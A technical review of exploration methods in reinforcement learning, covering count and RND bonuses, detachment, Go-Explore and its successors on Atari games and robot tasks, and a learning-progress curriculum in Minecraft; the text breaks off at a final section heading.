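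The training settings support this explanation. Suppose the agent reaches the final doors 1,000 actions after the early ones. Burda and colleagues discounted future bonuses by 0.99 per action, so a bonus of 1 behind the final doors would add only 0.00004 to the value of keeping a key. No realistic bonus could influence the choice from that distance. A discount factor of 0.999 would raise the added value to 0.37, but the agent performed worse when Burda and colleagues used that factor for the bonus.

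The discount factor for the task reward was already 0.999, so rewards that far ahead still count. Training limited every task reward to between −1 and 1, so opening a door counted as 1 at most. Opening two early doors therefore earns 2 immediately, and saving their keys is better if the agent goes on to collect at least six rewards from the final doors onwards. The two final doors supply two of these, and the treasure room and the next level could supply the rest. This calculation leaves out whatever lies behind the early doors, but it suggests that saving the keys is probably the better policy under the agent's own reward. If so, the agent fails to learn that policy because it reaches the later rewards too rarely for its value estimates to include them, while the early doors reward it for using the keys.

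The bonus also depends only on what is visible. The screen shows the number of keys, so carrying two keys changes how a familiar room looks, but only by a few pixels, which probably adds little to the prediction error.

The agent could reach nearly every other room, but it almost never arrived at the final doors with enough keys. Detachment doesn't describe this failure well, because the agent never visited the last room regularly and so had no familiar route to lose. Burda and colleagues report no experiment that removes the points for early doors, which would show how much the rival reward contributes, or that starts the agent at the final doors with two keys, which would show whether it can learn the rest of the level.

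### Why Pitfall scores stayed at zero

On Pitfall, neither RND nor PPO without a bonus found any positive reward. Bonuses can also lower the score. In Bellemare and colleagues' sticky-action tests of another learning algorithm, the average score was −156 with pseudo-counts and −9 without them. An agent that moves around more probably runs into more logs and holes.

Clipping rewards to the usual range of −1 to 1 makes these penalties more serious. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the relative size of rewards matters in Pitfall and that clipping removes it. A treasure worth thousands of points then counts no more than the loss of a single point. Clipping can't explain why agents never found the first treasure by following a bonus, but it does strengthen the incentive to avoid risky routes.

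Burda and colleagues also observed the effects of rival rewards. The agent with next-screen prediction behaved much as it had at the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge. The RND agent often kept interacting with dangerous objects after collecting the rewards it could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, it jumped back and forth over a rolling skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience.

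Agents may also have lost track of unexplored screens in Pitfall, but the scores can't show this, because an agent could score near zero whether it stayed near the start or got within one screen of a treasure.

### The same bonuses across all Atari games

The comparisons so far mix different bonuses with different learning algorithms and amounts of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) removed most of these differences in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They combined each bonus with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and tested it with sticky actions. The baseline was Rainbow with random actions, which made up 1% of its choices after early training.

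On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two pseudo-count bonuses each averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames, far above the baseline. RND was no better than the older pseudo-counts, which suggests that its higher scores elsewhere came from longer training and other parts of the agent.

The bonuses made no visible difference on six other games classed as hard to explore, except Gravitar, where the baseline did clearly better. On Pitfall, every method scored between −14 and −3 after 50 million frames. Across 60 Atari games, the bonuses helped on some games about as much as they hurt on others. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspected this might be because researchers usually tune the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, but tuning two of them on five other games didn't change the overall result.

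In the game Venture, the benefit of an exploration bonus depended on the learning algorithm. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, PPO scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with RND. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' experiments, Rainbow scored 1,460 when it explored through random actions alone and 1,435 with RND after 50 million frames. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's store of past experience may provide some of the benefit of a bonus, because the agent can train many times on an important event it has rarely seen.

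More training did not solve the problem. When Ali Taïga and colleagues extended it to a billion frames, scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell, and on Montezuma's Revenge only RND still benefited. They suggest that the agents eventually stop making progress and the bonus may collapse, leaving too little incentive to explore. This could be part of detachment, although they also note that tuning the settings for the longer training would probably improve the results.

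### An RND bonus that grows back

A prediction-error bonus can also rise again when the network that computes it forgets. In *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, Hwang and colleagues measured this in Jamesbond, an Atari game in which the player moves in only one direction. The bonus for the opening screen kept rising during training, even though the agent saw that screen at the start of every game.

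Hwang and colleagues then recorded a game played by an agent trained on 20 million frames. They computed the bonus for the moments just before the agent died, using three versions of the RND network trained on 20, 60 and 100 million frames. The bonus fell between 20 and 60 million frames but rose again by 100 million. By then the agent was reaching the ocean more often, and training on images of its different background and enemies may have made the network forget the earlier ones.

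A simpler experiment supports this explanation. It trained an RND network on the observations of an agent moving at random in a grid of 100 squares. With episodes of constant length, the prediction error for the starting square kept falling. When the episodes gradually became longer, the error rose again, because the network trained on more and more observations of other squares between visits to the start. An agent that gets better at a game usually survives longer, so its progress can cause this forgetting.

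The renewed bonus has almost the opposite effect of an exhausted one. It draws the agent back to places it already knows, and in Jamesbond it rewards the moments before the agent's death. This makes it another rival reward. Its effect on the score is less clear. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' comparison, Rainbow scored 633 with RND and 601 without a bonus after 50 million frames, but Hwang and colleagues saw the bonus recover only later in training.

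### Novelty that restarts every episode

The main way to address exhausted bonuses is to renew them. Never Give Up, an algorithm published in 2020, combines two kinds of novelty. One depends only on what the agent has seen in the current episode and resets in the next. The other fades over all of training, as RND's bonus does.

In the corridor from the two-maze example, an ordinary count bonus for a cell falls to 0.01 after 10,000 visits. A count that restarts every episode gives a bonus of 1 for the first visit to that cell in each episode, so an agent that has forgotten the route is rewarded for each step it relearns. However, the familiar cells of the other maze also give a bonus of 1 again, so the part of the bonus that fades over training is still needed to direct the agent towards the frontier.

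Agent57, also from 2020, builds on Never Give Up. It learns several value estimates that weight the bonus and the task reward differently, and identifies during training which of them earns the most. Ecoffet and colleagues report that it averaged 18,756 points on Pitfall and 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge after 100 billion frames.

Agent57's Pitfall score shows that an agent with intrinsic rewards can find the treasures, but the test was easier because it had no sticky actions. The only randomness was a pause of up to 30 steps at the start of each game, so memorising action sequences was much more useful. In early experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues found that removing sticky actions made the problem far simpler. Agent57 also had about 50 times as much training as the RND agent, and no comparison isolates the contribution of the restarting bonus.

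The Montezuma's Revenge score is more surprising because it is only 15% higher than RND's, despite the easier test and the extra training, and well below the 14,000 points for completing the first level. If exhausted bonuses had been the main obstacle, a bonus that restarts every episode should have helped more. The agent's failure to save keys is a better explanation, since restarting the bonus doesn't fix that and may even make the rooms behind the early doors attractive again in every episode.

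Ecoffet and colleagues objected that renewed bonuses could lead to an endless cycle of relearning and forgetting, but this has not been tested on these games. Agent57's Pitfall score shows that any such cycle did not prevent progress there, but one may still have occurred.

In the closest experiment, Hwang and colleagues let an agent's visit counts shrink over time in a small environment with a chain of six rooms. With permanent counts, the agent reached an average reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. When the counts shrank by 0.05% at each iteration, it did worse, and at 0.1% its reward was almost zero. At 0.1%, the count for a place that the agent has stopped visiting halves in about 700 iterations. Even a place that it visits at every iteration never gets a count above 1,000, so the agent keeps receiving a bonus of at least 0.03 in familiar rooms. This supports the worry about bonuses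 that grow back everywhere, but the experiment did not test forgetting a route or a bonus that restarts only between episodes.

### How much of the failure is detachment

The experiments give fairly good evidence for the exhausted bonus, which is one half of detachment in the narrow sense. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with only the RND bonus, four of five runs in the best setting reached a top score of 6,700, and one run found 21 rooms. But the scores were not consistently high. The agents had no incentive to keep collecting keys and other objects once this became repetitive. Adding the task reward reduced the differences between settings, probably because it preserved useful behaviour after the bonus faded.

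Burda and colleagues also found signs that the bonus can fade before the policy has learned enough from it. They had the agent play more games in parallel while keeping the rate at which the bonus faded the same. This gave the policy more experience to learn from before the bonus disappeared, and scores rose, up to an average of 10,070 with 1,024 parallel games. The result supports the idea but doesn't prove it, because more experience could have raised the scores by itself.

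Evidence for the other half, a forgotten route, is much weaker. Burda and colleagues mention that results on Montezuma's Revenge depend heavily on single choices, such as going left or right from the first room. This resembles the combination lock, where a run could settle on one branch and miss the other. But their best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms, so they can't have permanently forgotten a large part of the level.

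A policy may also stop improving without forgetting anything. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines RND agents on Montezuma's Revenge for plasticity loss, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. Each new room adds images unlike the earlier ones, and such changes during training can cause plasticity loss. An affected agent might still reach the frontier easily but fail to learn the next obstacle.

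Detachment therefore probably contributes to some stalled runs on Montezuma's Revenge, but the best-documented failure there, in which agents spend their keys, has a different cause. On Pitfall, penalties and distracting rewards are at least as plausible as detachment. Scores alone aren't enough to determine how much detachment contributes. To test this directly, researchers could save copies of the policy during training and check whether the latest policy can still reach each room the agent has stopped visiting when the reward for going there is restored.

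## Go-Explore on Atari games and a robot arm

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to prevent detachment and derailment. It returns the agent to a state from its archive without random actions on the way, and only then lets it explore. On Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, it scored far higher than agents with novelty or prediction-error bonuses. It also solved a simulated robot task in which an agent with a count-based bonus often touched an object but rarely grasped it. Its best results depended on a simulator that can reload saved states and on state descriptions the researchers wrote by hand. Later work has removed the need for only some of this help.

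### The algorithm step by step

In its standard version, Go-Explore works in two phases. The exploration phase searches for a sequence of actions that scores well, without training a neural network. It starts with an archive that contains only the beginning of the game and repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** The algorithm picks a cell from the archive. A cell is a group of similar states that the archive treats as one entry.
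2. **Return.** The simulator reloads the state saved for that cell, so the agent is there immediately.
3. **Explore.** The agent takes 100 random actions in an Atari game, or 30 with the robot arm. It usually repeats its previous action (with a probability of 95% or 90%), because that takes it further than changing direction at every step.
4. **Update.** Every new cell goes into the archive, together with a saved state and the actions that led there. If the archive already contains the cell, the new route replaces the old one when it scores higher or is shorter.

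This phase produces a list of actions that works only if the game behaves exactly the same way again. The second phase, robustification, uses such lists to train a policy that can cope with randomness. It relies on the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen published in 2018. Training begins shortly before the end of a recorded run. Each time the agent matches the recorded score from its starting point, that point moves a little earlier, until the agent can play from the beginning.

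Ecoffet and colleagues trained each Atari policy on ten recordings from separate explorations and switched on sticky actions in this phase. They also scaled the rewards instead of clipping them, so Pitfall's treasures kept their higher value.

### How the archive keeps a frontier available

The algorithm selects cells at random, but not with equal probability. In most of the experiments, the weight of a cell is

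W = 1/√(C + 1),

where C is the number of exploration rounds that have visited the cell. The probability of selecting a cell is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

In the two-maze example, the frontier cell at the end of the western corridor had 4 visits and the other 49 cells had 10,000 each. Suppose the eastern maze has 200 cells, also visited 10,000 times each. The frontier cell then has a weight of 0.45, and the 249 familiar cells have a weight of 0.01 each, or 2.49 in total. Go-Explore therefore selects the frontier with a probability of 15%, or about once every seven rounds. If 100 further rounds from there find nothing new, the probability falls to 4%, but no cell's probability ever reaches zero.

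This weight has almost the same formula as the count-based bonus, but it directly determines where the next attempt starts. The agent doesn't have to train a policy to get there first, so it can't forget the route. It also can't derail on the way, because reloading a state involves no actions.

The exploration phase doesn't train on rewards, so the agent can't learn from penalties to stand still, as earlier agents did in Pitfall. Because Go-Explore avoids this problem as well as detachment and derailment, its success is harder to interpret. A high score shows that the combination works, but doesn't show that detachment or derailment held back earlier agents.

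### What counts as a different state

Go-Explore groups similar screens into cells, because the archive would grow too large if every slightly different screen were a separate cell, and the algorithm would have nothing to choose from if all screens belonged to one. One version does this without any knowledge of the game by shrinking each screen to a small grey image. In the 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues used images of 11 × 8 pixels with eight shades of grey, and two screens belonged to the same cell if their small images were identical.

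In the 2021 paper, the algorithm adjusts the image size and the number of shades as it explores. It tests possible settings on a sample of recent screens and gives each setting a score:

score = evenness / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells the setting produces and T is the target number. Evenness is 1 if the screens are spread equally over the cells and lower if most of them fall into a few. A setting that produces exactly the target number of cells keeps its full score, while one that produces four times as many loses half.

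A second version uses knowledge of the game. In Pitfall, a cell consists of the room and the agent's approximate position. In Montezuma's Revenge, it also includes the level and the keys the agent is carrying. Small hand-written detectors read this information from the screen.

Including the keys in the cell description matters because the archive keeps only the higher-scoring route to each cell. Suppose two routes lead to the same spot in Montezuma's Revenge. On one, the agent still has two keys, and on the other it has used them on early doors and so has more points. If cells recorded only the position, the archive would keep the second route and delete the first, which can still open the final doors. Recording the keys as well puts the routes in different cells, so the archive keeps both.

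Ecoffet and colleagues also changed the selection weights for this game. Cells with unvisited neighbours get a little extra weight, and the cell with the most keys at each position gets an extra 1, equal to the basic weight of a cell that no round has visited. A cell's weight falls tenfold for each level it lies behind the most advanced level reached. The researchers thus built in the knowledge that keys are worth saving, which the agents with an RND bonus had failed to learn.

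### Atari results

The table shows the average scores of the final policies in the 2021 paper, all tested with sticky actions.

| Version | What defines a cell | How the agent returns | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without game knowledge | Shrunken screen | Reloads a saved state | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| With game knowledge | Room and position, plus level and keys in Montezuma's Revenge | Reloads a saved state | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
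| With game knowledge and a learned return policy | Same as above | Plays its way back | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Even without game knowledge, Go-Explore scored nearly four times the previous best of 11,618 on Montezuma's Revenge and slightly beat the average human on Pitfall. Its Montezuma's Revenge score was also about three times what an agent gets for completing the first level, so the shrunken screens were good enough to get past the doors that had stopped most RND agents.

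With game knowledge, the exploration phase found every room of Pitfall, and the final policy came close to the maximum score. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average score exceeded the human world record of 1.2 million. The test's cap of 400,000 frames per game was the main limit on that score.

An archive can keep a frontier available only if its cells distinguish that frontier from places the agent has already visited, and the Pitfall results show how much this matters. Pitfall has no keys, and Ecoffet and colleagues found no special selection weights that helped much there. The only important change was to describe states by room and position instead of by a small image, which raised the score about 15-fold. Extending exploration with the small images from 2 billion to 5 billion frames helped far less, raising the average score of the best recorded runs from 6,945 to 7,875.

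### A robot arm that touches but rarely grasps

The robot experiment is a better test of the causes, because Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with a bonus-driven agent that used the same cells. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. It received a reward only when the object was on the specified shelf. The arm had nine independently controlled joints, so random movements almost never earned the reward. PPO without a bonus found no reward in a billion frames.

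A cell recorded the rough position of the gripper, whether one or both of its fingers touched the object, and whether the object was on the target shelf. For shelves with doors, it also recorded the positions of the door and the latch. With these cells, the exploration phase reliably found successful runs for all four shelves within 20 million frames. Robustification then produced a dependable policy in 198 of 200 cases.

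The comparison agent was PPO with a bonus of 1/√N for each cell it entered. It trained for at least a billion frames, 50 times as long as Go-Explore's exploration phase, and never found the reward. It discovered only a fraction of the cells, because most of those it missed require holding and lifting the object.

To find out where this agent got stuck, Ecoffet and colleagues looked at the visit counts of 20 runs. In every run, the agent had touched the object with one finger and grasped it with both, but in 18 runs the grasping count was at most a tenth of the touching count. In one of the other two runs, the agent never lifted the object, and in the other it did, but the lifting count was less than a tenth of the grasping count.

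These counts are evidence that the bonus was not exhausted. If the agent had touched the object in 100,000 episodes and grasped it in 10,000, the bonus would be 0.003 for touching and 0.01 for grasping. Grasping cells often had some of the lowest counts of any cells found, and therefore some of the highest bonuses. The agent kept reaching the object but rarely grasped it, even though grasping it would have earned a larger bonus than touching it again. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to derailment. The randomness that PPO adds to its actions for exploration probably disturbed the precise movements that grasping requires.

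The explanation is plausible, though the counts don't prove it. An agent could also fail to grasp reliably because the skill is hard to learn, even without added randomness. The robustification phase makes this less likely, since it also used PPO and learned to grasp in nearly every case. But that phase had recorded runs to learn from and could start training with the object already in the gripper. The bonus for grasping was also high only relative to other bonuses, and the agent may have collected more in total by moving the gripper through many cells. Running the trained policy without random variation would test directly whether it then grasps more often, but Ecoffet and colleagues don't report doing this.

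Saved states can also help when the cause is neither detachment nor derailment. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that learns to open doors in simulation. The researchers divided the task into stages and saved the simulation whenever the robot entered a new one. The robot reached all stages after about 1,700 training iterations with 100 saved states, but needed more than 4,000 with 10.

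Without saved states, the robot learned to avoid the stage in which it has to grasp the door handle, because clumsy early attempts led to collisions, which carried a penalty. It abandoned a necessary subgoal because of that penalty, not because a bonus had run out. The rewards were the same in all three tests, so starting some attempts at the difficult stage was enough to overcome the penalty. Starting an agent at the frontier can therefore also help one that has learned to avoid a step, so success after this change is weaker evidence of detachment than it seems.

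### Returning without reloading a saved state

The most obvious objection to Go-Explore is that reloading an earlier state is impossible in the real world. A robot can't return to the moment before it dropped a cup, for example. Reloading also makes the comparison with bonus-driven agents unequal, because those agents had to play their way back to the frontier every time.

One reply is that most of this training takes place in simulators anyway, and the final policy doesn't need to reload saved states. Some applications run entirely in a simulator. *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games* (2026), for example, uses Go-Explore to test game levels during design. The first time the search selects a saved state, a trained policy chooses the actions that follow, which makes the search more efficient than using random actions alone.

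In another version of Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues trained a network to return to archived cells, with the target cell as part of its input. Distant targets are hard to learn to reach, so the algorithm gives the network each cell along the archived route in turn. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches on the way and 3 for the last one. It may skip up to nine cells, so it can find shortcuts.

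This design deals with both parts of detachment. The archive still contains the route if the network forgets it, and the reward for following the route doesn't shrink with repetition. An agent that has forgotten the route can therefore relearn it cell by cell.

To limit derailment, the algorithm adds extra randomness only when the agent is stuck. If reaching the next cell takes longer than it did on the archived route, the algorithm divides the network's preferences for the different actions by

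1 + (0.01 × steps overdue)².

This factor is 1 while the agent is on time, 2 when it is 100 steps late and 5 when it is 200 steps late. The larger the factor, the more evenly the agent chooses among actions. A small general incentive for varied actions remains, so the way back still involves some randomness.

After arriving, the agent explores with random actions half the time. The other half, the network keeps control and receives new target cells, including some that aren't in the archive yet. Exploring with the network found about four times as many new cells as random actions did. A network that has learned to jump over one obstacle can use that skill at the next, whereas an agent acting randomly has to solve each obstacle from scratch.

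The learned return policy scored about one-eighteenth as much on Montezuma's Revenge as the version that reloads states and uses the same game knowledge, and about a fifth as much on Pitfall. But it had roughly half as much training, and its scores were still rising at the end. Its 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge were about 12 times the RND agent's score. Reloading therefore accounts for much of the best results, but not for all of Go-Explore's advantage. Ecoffet and colleagues didn't test the learned return policy without game knowledge, so the remaining advantage includes any benefit from that knowledge.

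### Lucky routes that no policy can repeat

Reloading has another drawback. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a busy highway. It could take an overpass some distance away or run between the cars, which no policy can do safely because the traffic is different every time. Go-Explore will probably find a way through the traffic because it saves the state after every lucky step. This route is shorter, so it replaces the overpass in the archive, and the robustification phase then has to learn something impossible.

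Suppose the highway has six lanes and random movement gets the robot safely across each lane one time in ten. Without saved states, it would cross the whole highway once in a million attempts. With a saved state after each lane, it needs about 60 attempts. Saving states in this way also lets Go-Explore get past a series of hard but necessary steps. However, the archive doesn't distinguish between difficult steps that the agent can learn and steps it can pass only by luck.

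A route can also be a bad choice even when luck plays no part. In *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022) point out that in Montezuma's Revenge, the character can reach the bottom of a ladder to the first key in two ways, and the shorter one is a fatal jump. If losing a life ends the episode, as it did in their tests, an archive that keeps the shortest routes will keep the jump, and the agent can't continue from there.

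Unrepeatable routes caused little trouble in the original experiments. Robustification nearly always worked for the robot arm, and on most of the 11 Atari games tested in full, the final policy scored higher than the recorded runs. But the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588 on Gravitar and from 3,074 to 2,281 on Venture. Unrepeatable routes could explain these losses, but so could other problems in training.

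The learned return policy makes the problem less likely, because the agent has to cross the highway again on every trip and will usually fail. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest recording how often the agent reaches each cell and replacing a long route only when the shorter one is reliable. With reloading, the algorithm could run the whole search several times and keep the kinds of routes it finds repeatedly. Ecoffet and colleagues leave both ideas for future work.

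### Cells that name the subgoals in advance

Another objection is that the designers had already identified the necessary subgoals and defined the cells so that the algorithm treated them as separate states. The robot's cells recorded whether the gripper touched or grasped the object, and those for Montezuma's Revenge recorded the keys. Designers couldn't do this for a task whose subgoals nobody knows.

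The robot experiment partly answers the objection, because the bonus-driven agent used the same cells and still failed. Knowing the subgoals was not enough, though it may have been necessary. Gallouédec and Dellandréa tested their own implementation of Go-Explore on a different simulated arm, using a plain grid of gripper and object positions as cells. The agent never learned to grasp, which they attribute to the cells. However, their version also used a learned return policy instead of reloading states, so the test doesn't show which of the two differences mattered more.

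Latent Go-Explore replaces Go-Explore's cells with a network that learns, while the agent explores, to describe each state with a short list of numbers. The algorithm then estimates how crowded the area around each visited state is and usually picks a target in a sparse area. A learned policy takes the agent there through a series of intermediate states, and the agent explores from the target with random actions.

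In a small maze, Latent Go-Explore covered almost the entire space in 100,000 steps and did better than Go-Explore with a well-chosen grid. Two agents with prediction-based bonuses explored hardly more than an agent moving at random. Gallouédec and Dellandréa suspect that the agents' bonuses quickly fell to zero because the maze was so predictable. Latent Go-Explore also explored clearly more than all the other methods with the robot arm.

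On the two Atari games, the advantage was slight and based on three runs per method. Both Latent Go-Explore and the version of Go-Explore without game knowledge or reloading found far fewer cells than the full Go-Explore algorithm. The experiments measured only how much of the environment the agents explored, not how well they could then perform a task. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, add that a network needs varied experience to learn a useful description of the states, but the agent needs such a description to collect varied experience.

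Mhammedi and Cohan's method, Go-With-Uncertainty, doesn't use cells but still reloads saved states. In the Atari experiments, it runs 128 copies of the game in four groups. Each copy makes a few random moves and then saves its state. If a copy loses a life, it continues from the state of the best surviving copy in its group. The best copy is the one with the most points, with ties broken by which screen has the highest RND prediction error. From time to time, the whole group moves to the best copy's state.

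Policies trained with the backward algorithm averaged 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall. The Pitfall score nearly matches that of Go-Explore with game knowledge, although the new method had no information about rooms or positions. Exploration also used sticky actions. It could still find unrepeatable routes, because a saved state preserves a lucky outcome, but the final policies scored well above the runs they learned from.

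When Mhammedi and Cohan picked a surviving copy at random instead of by points and novelty, the search no longer completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The algorithm therefore needs a good way to choose among saved states as well as the ability to return to them. RND's prediction error helps considerably with this choice, even though agents that received the same kind of error as a reward got stuck in the first level.

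The method still depends on some knowledge of the tasks. In Pitfall, Mhammedi and Cohan treated every loss of points as a death and switched off the game's timer during exploration. They also applied the method to a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, use a hammer or move a ball. The final policies succeeded in at least 95% of attempts, using only camera images. During exploration, however, they gave the hand an extra reward for first touching the handle, hammer or ball, and counted losing contact as failure. They had again specified the necessary subgoal in advance, although far less precisely than a detailed reward for every movement would.

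Returning to saved states does not protect against rival rewards either. Mhammedi and Cohan discovered a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that gives the agent points for a key when it jumps from a rope onto a certain platform. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can repeat this forever. Since their method ranks copies by points first, it would have stayed in that level indefinitely. They had to write a detector that treats using the bug as a death.

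### Neglected places in a large archive

An archive prevents the agent from losing a frontier, but the algorithm may still rarely select it, for example when cells are too large. Gallouédec and Dellandréa ran Go-Explore in their maze with different grids, and with a coarse grid some areas remained unexplored. The agent visited the neighbouring cells so often that the algorithm stopped selecting them before the agent had found the way into the next cell. This is close to detachment, except that the algorithm overlooks the frontier because it counts visits to the whole cell.

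The agent also selects the frontier less often as the number of familiar cells grows. In the two-maze example, the frontier had a 15% chance of selection in an archive with 249 familiar cells. With 25,000 familiar cells, the chance is 0.18%, or about one round in 560. The agent can still reach the frontier, but it spends most of its effort on places where there is nothing new to find.

Carlson (2026) proves in *TopoExplore* that this dilution is a general problem for selection rules like Go-Explore's, in which cell weights can differ only by a limited factor. When visited cells surround an unvisited region, his alternative gives the cells along its edge extra weight, which grows with the size of the archive. Each failed attempt to enter from an edge cell reduces that cell's share. After enough failures at every edge cell, the algorithm treats the region as closed.

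Carlson tested this addition in 189 small artificial worlds, with a limit of a million steps in each. Go-Explore found the goal in 152 of them, the new method in 167, and PPO with RND in only 4. This suggests that the advantage of an archive isn't specific to Atari games, though only the two archive methods could reload states.

The difference was larger in worlds designed to cause dilution. In an open area with six or eight enclosed chambers far apart, the new method entered every chamber in all five runs, while Go-Explore did so in one or two. In another world, with eight chambers along a spiral of narrow corridors, neither Go-Explore nor the basic version of the new method entered every chamber in any of 30 runs. A version that also favoured doorways and other bottlenecks succeeded in 28.

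On Montezuma's Revenge, giving extra weight to surrounded regions made no significant difference to the score. The agent rarely visits all the rooms around another room before entering it. When it did, 33% to 45% of selections went to the surrounding rooms, and in five of six cases the agent entered the unvisited room sooner than in the matching run without the extra weight.

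## A learning-progress curriculum in Minecraft

A curriculum decides which task an agent practises next, much as Go-Explore decides which state it explores from next. A learning-progress curriculum favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, tested one in Minecraft, where players need simple tools and materials to get better ones. With their full method, the agent learned to obtain 82 items on request, compared with 17 when it practised items at random. Most of this gain came from a separate exploration bonus. The curriculum itself gives the agent little practice on items it has never obtained, because they show no progress.

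### The "Simon Says" task

Each request in the "Simon Says" task names one of 107 items, and the agent has five minutes, or 1,500 time steps, to obtain it. The agent receives the request, a small image of the world and a list of what it is carrying. Success gives a reward of 1, and the next request follows in the same world. An episode lasts at most 30 minutes and ends early if the agent dies or fails twice in a row. Half the time, the agent keeps its belongings for the next episode.

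Some items, such as dirt, are available almost everywhere, but others take many steps to get. To get a diamond, the agent has to complete a long chain of subgoals, each necessary for the next: cut wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better pickaxe, mine iron ore, smelt it in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe, and then find a diamond deep underground.

Practising all items equally often is wasteful when they depend on each other like this. If only ten of the 107 items are learnable at a given moment, more than 90% of attempts go to items the agent has already mastered or can't get yet.

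An obvious alternative, practising items with a medium success rate, can keep the agent working on items it has already mastered. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of jungle planks, which the agent can only collect if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, its success rate never exceeds 20%, even when it has nothing left to learn. A rule based on medium success rates might select this item forever, but one based on changes in the success rate would move on once the rate levelled off.

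### Estimating progress from noisy results

Learning progress on a task is the slope of its success rate over time. It is hard to measure because the agent's true success rate is unknown. If the true rate is 50% and researchers measure it twice, with 200 attempts each time, chance alone gives the difference between the two results a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the measurements are close together in time, this noise hides any real change. If they are far apart, the estimate misses recent changes in the slope.

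Kanitscheider and colleagues derive the expected squared error of such an estimate for short gaps:

error² ≈ 2σ²/(n·Δt²) + ¼·c²·Δt²

Here Δt is the time between the measurements, n is the number of attempts in each, σ² is the variance of a single attempt, and c is the curvature of the success-rate curve. The first term shrinks as the gap grows, and the second increases. The error is smallest at

Δt = (8σ²/(n·c²))^¼,

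so with 16 times as many attempts, the best gap is half as long.

To use all past measurements instead of only two, the curriculum keeps two running averages for each task:

p_fast ← p_fast + α·(measured success rate − p_fast)

p_slow ← p_slow + α·(p_fast − p_slow)

The constant α sets how quickly the averages respond. The slow average smooths the fast one again, so it lags further behind. If the true rate rises steadily with slope m, and T is the time scale of the averaging, the fast average settles m·T below the true rate and the slow one 2·m·T below it. The difference is therefore

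p_fast − p_slow = m·T,

which is proportional to the slope. In the Minecraft experiment, T was 1,250 training steps. An item whose success rate rises by one percentage point every 100 steps would settle at a difference of 12.5 points.

Before subtracting, the curriculum converts both averages with the function

f(p) = 0.9·p / (p + 0.1·(1 − 2p)).

This function magnifies differences between low success rates. An increase from 10% to 20% counts as 0.19, while one from 60% to 70% counts as only 0.02. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted the agent to learn many items moderately well rather than a few perfectly. The conversion also compensates for the delay in the averages, because it emphasises the start of learning, when success rates are lowest.

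The score comes in two forms:

one-way progress = max(0, f(p_fast) − f(p_slow))

two-way progress = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|

One-way progress counts only improvements, while two-way progress also counts declines. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, had already used the absolute slope of the learning curve so that an agent would return to tasks it was forgetting. Using the absolute slope improved almost all of their algorithms when they trained a network to add numbers.

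### Four tasks and their scores

The following made-up values show how the formula treats four tasks at different stages:

| Task | Slow average | Fast average | One-way progress | Two-way progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt, mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Iron pickaxe, improving | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Furnace, being forgotten | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Diamond, never obtained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

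The iron pickaxe scores highest because f emphasises low success rates, even though the furnace's success rate has changed three times as much. Only the two-way score reflects that the agent is forgetting how to make a furnace. The diamond scores zero, as would an item that doesn't exist in the game.

The curriculum then converts these scores into probabilities, giving about 90% of the practice to the highest-scoring 20% of tasks. A cap on each task's weight prevents one or two tasks from taking nearly all the practice. If the other tasks share the remaining 10% equally, each gets one-eighth of the practice it would get under uniform random choice. The agent therefore still practises tasks with a score of zero, but rarely.

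### How many items each method learned

Kanitscheider and colleagues counted an item as learned if the agent obtained it in at least 5% of attempts.

| Choice of items | Exploration bonus | Items learned | Most advanced items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 17 | Simple surface items, such as wooden tools |
| Random | For all items | 43 | Stone tools and a few iron items |
| Random | Only for items not yet learned | About 70 | Most iron and redstone items |
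| One-way progress | Only for items not yet learned | 79, with repeated collapses | Not stable |
| Two-way progress | Only for items not yet learned | 82 | Half of the gold items and a few diamond items |

When tasks were chosen at random and there was no bonus, the agent stopped improving early. The two kinds of bonus raised the count from 17 to about 70, and choosing tasks by two-way learning progress added about 12 more. Kanitscheider and colleagues didn't run the curriculum without a bonus, so their experiment can't show how far learning progress alone would have taken the agent.

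Each row also comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. Kanitscheider and colleagues found little variation between runs, but they show no repeated runs. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 17 and 82 items. It could more plausibly explain the gap between 70 and 82, and the gap between 79 and 82 is too small to mean anything. They published the experiment as unfinished work and did not compare the curriculum to other methods.

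### What the exploration bonus adds

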